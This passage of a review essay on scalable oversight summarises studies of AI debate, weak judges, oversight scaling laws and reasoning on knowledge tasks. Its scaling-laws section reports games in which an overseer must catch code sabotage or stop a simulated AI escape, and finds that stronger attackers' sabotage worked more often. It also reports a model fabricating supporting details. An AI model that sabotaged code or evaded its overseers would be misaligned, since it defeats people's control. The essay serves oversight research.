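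This is evidence against treating the gaps as interchangeable, but it isn't a clean test. A judge without the article often has to guess, so it has a lot of room to improve, while a judge that can see a math problem may well solve it alone. Kenton and colleagues used one set of very hard science questions with and without an expert's explanation for the debaters to quote, but the explanation changed what the debaters knew as well as what the judge was missing.

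Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than weigh arguments. They read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. Unlike a quotation, which is useful to anyone who trusts the software that checked it, a logical objection helps only a judge that can follow it.

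### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that lacks only ability. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. It could see the whole problem, the solution and the arguments.

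The consultancy version had no critic, but the researchers never forced the model to defend an answer it considered wrong. This makes consultancy a fairer comparison than in earlier studies. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything.

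| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
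| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The gain in the top row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it was still too large to be due to chance. The small changes in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance.

The size of the gap between the models doesn't explain this pattern, since the two Qwen pairs had similar gaps and only one benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge also checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, the judge did its own check of the solution in 91% to 100% of its correct verdicts after a debate. For gpt-oss-20B, this share fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with debate, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation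 is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs.

In successful debates, the critic gave the judge something small to check, such as an input on which the program fails. This evidence plays much the same role as a genuine quotation, except that the judge has to do the checking. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to about the critic's level but not clearly above it.

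These results partly support the reduction argument. Debate can help judges who lack ability as well as those who lack facts, but a judge needs some ability to use that help. A program can check every answer in these tasks, so the results may not apply to subjects where nobody can point to a failing input.

### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, describes experiments in which 507 non-experts judged debates about ten scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about these topics. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Nobody checked the debaters' claims against a source.

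Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after a debate, while consultancy made no clear difference. If all 92 had guessed after the debate, about 46 would have been right, and guessers would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate probably changed some mistaken beliefs, but it is less certain that it taught people which statement was true. Judges who rated their confidence afterwards at 75 or more out of 100 were more reliable, with 74% answering correctly.

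AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave the models no beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little and could mislead them on many questions.

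The judges in the human experiment lacked facts and got no verified quotations. They could still test the debaters' claims against what they knew about the world, which a judge of an invented story or a coin flip can't do. But the human judges also lacked expertise, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate made up for missing facts or missing expertise.

### How success falls as the gap grows

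Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker overseer's chance of success depends on the size of the gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *E*₁ and its opponent *E*₂, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A player 400 points behind should therefore win one game in 11. Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They rated the models separately on four oversight games, since a model 400 points behind in general ability may be closer to its opponent in a particular game.

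| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

In these estimates, the overseer can work through a chain, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate looks much safer than the other games partly because a judge who picks between two answers at random is right half the time.

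The ratings also changed differently as models improved. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, better models made better judges, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. The overseer can read the entire program, so hidden data can't explain its failures. Stronger attackers did better mostly because their sabotage worked more often, and they were no better at hiding sabotage that worked.

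General ability combines knowledge, reasoning and language skill, so a 400-point gap could come from any mixture of the three. A developer can use the ratings to help estimate how strong an overseer needs to be, but not to determine whether the overseer needs more data or more time.

### Thinking longer about a missing fact

Language models can now reason at length before they answer, so researchers can test whether extra computation makes up for missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on factual questions without access to search, and varied how long they reasoned.

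Reasoning longer rarely made the models more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much and got about the same number of questions right. The two Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because the lowest settings had cut their reasoning short.

Some models also made more mistakes when they reasoned longer. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens on one test, the share of questions it got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points. Almost all of gpt-oss-20b's new mistakes were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one case it first wrote that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details until it was fairly confident of the year, which was wrong.

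Zhao and colleagues then tested GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy stayed the same and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

They explained the difference with the data-processing inequality, which here means that reasoning can't add to the information in the model's weights. If an answer has *m* equally likely possibilities and the trained model contains *I* bits of information about it, then

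*P*(wrong) ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

For example, suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in the training data. Then *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. (The true figure for guessing is 99.7%, since the formula gives only a lower limit.)

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Thinking does help with some facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text up to where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They then asked about the fact in other ways, sometimes in reverse. A model might have stored the fact that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name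 the band that played its first show there.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still couldn't reliably recall a quarter to a third of them, and with thinking this fell to 11% or 12%. Across the models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that the model didn't seem to have stored, and some of those may have been good guesses or stored facts that the test missed.

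It isn't obvious why thinking should help with recalling a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested two explanations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that writing more text might give the network extra steps of computation, whatever the text says. The second is that writing down related facts might make the right one easier to retrieve. According to Calderon and colleagues, the study found that both effects contribute.

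This fits with the results of Zhao and colleagues. They agree that turning thinking on can help, and found only that adding more of it soon stops helping. If a model has stored a fact but can't recall it, or could find it with a search tool, the gap is only computational. Thinking longer doesn't close the knowledge gap that remains when a fact is neither stored nor searchable.

The reduction argument can accommodate all of this, but developers can't assume that a judge has the data. If an AI judge keeps getting factual disputes wrong, giving it more time to think is likely to help only if it already has the facts or can look them up. Otherwise the extra time may only make it more confident in its wrong verdicts.

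### A judge with all the data and plenty of time

None of these experiments isolates an intuition gap. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters differed from their judges only in access to information. Parrish and colleagues gave their judges the whole story but not enough time to read it. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see everything, but the critics could often support an objection with a concrete example. To test the reduction argument on intuition, researchers would have to give a judge all the data and ample time, then have the judge evaluate a model whose remaining advantage is a learned sense that it can't explain.

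Photographs of the retina would be a good subject, because networks can tell men's eyes from women's far better than people can, and each patient's sex is on record. Working full-time and spending ten seconds on each, one person could look at all 1.8 million photographs used to train the largest network in about two and a half years, whereas no one could read all of a language model's training text. Judges could study the labeled photographs with software for measuring blood vessels, then decide whether new photographs show a man's or a woman's eye.

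Some judges would work alone, and others would hear two AI debaters argue for opposite answers, so that they couldn't simply trust the network's record. If the judges who worked alone eventually matched the network, the gap in intuition would have come from a shortage of time and data. If they fell short, the debates would show whether the network could pass on what it had learned. The chess study with grandmasters came close to this, but it tested whether players could learn AlphaZero's ideas rather than judge a dispute about them.

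The experiment would also need debaters that can both detect the pattern and describe it. The networks that classify retinal images produce only a score, and a language model defending that score may invent reasons unrelated to how the network reached it.
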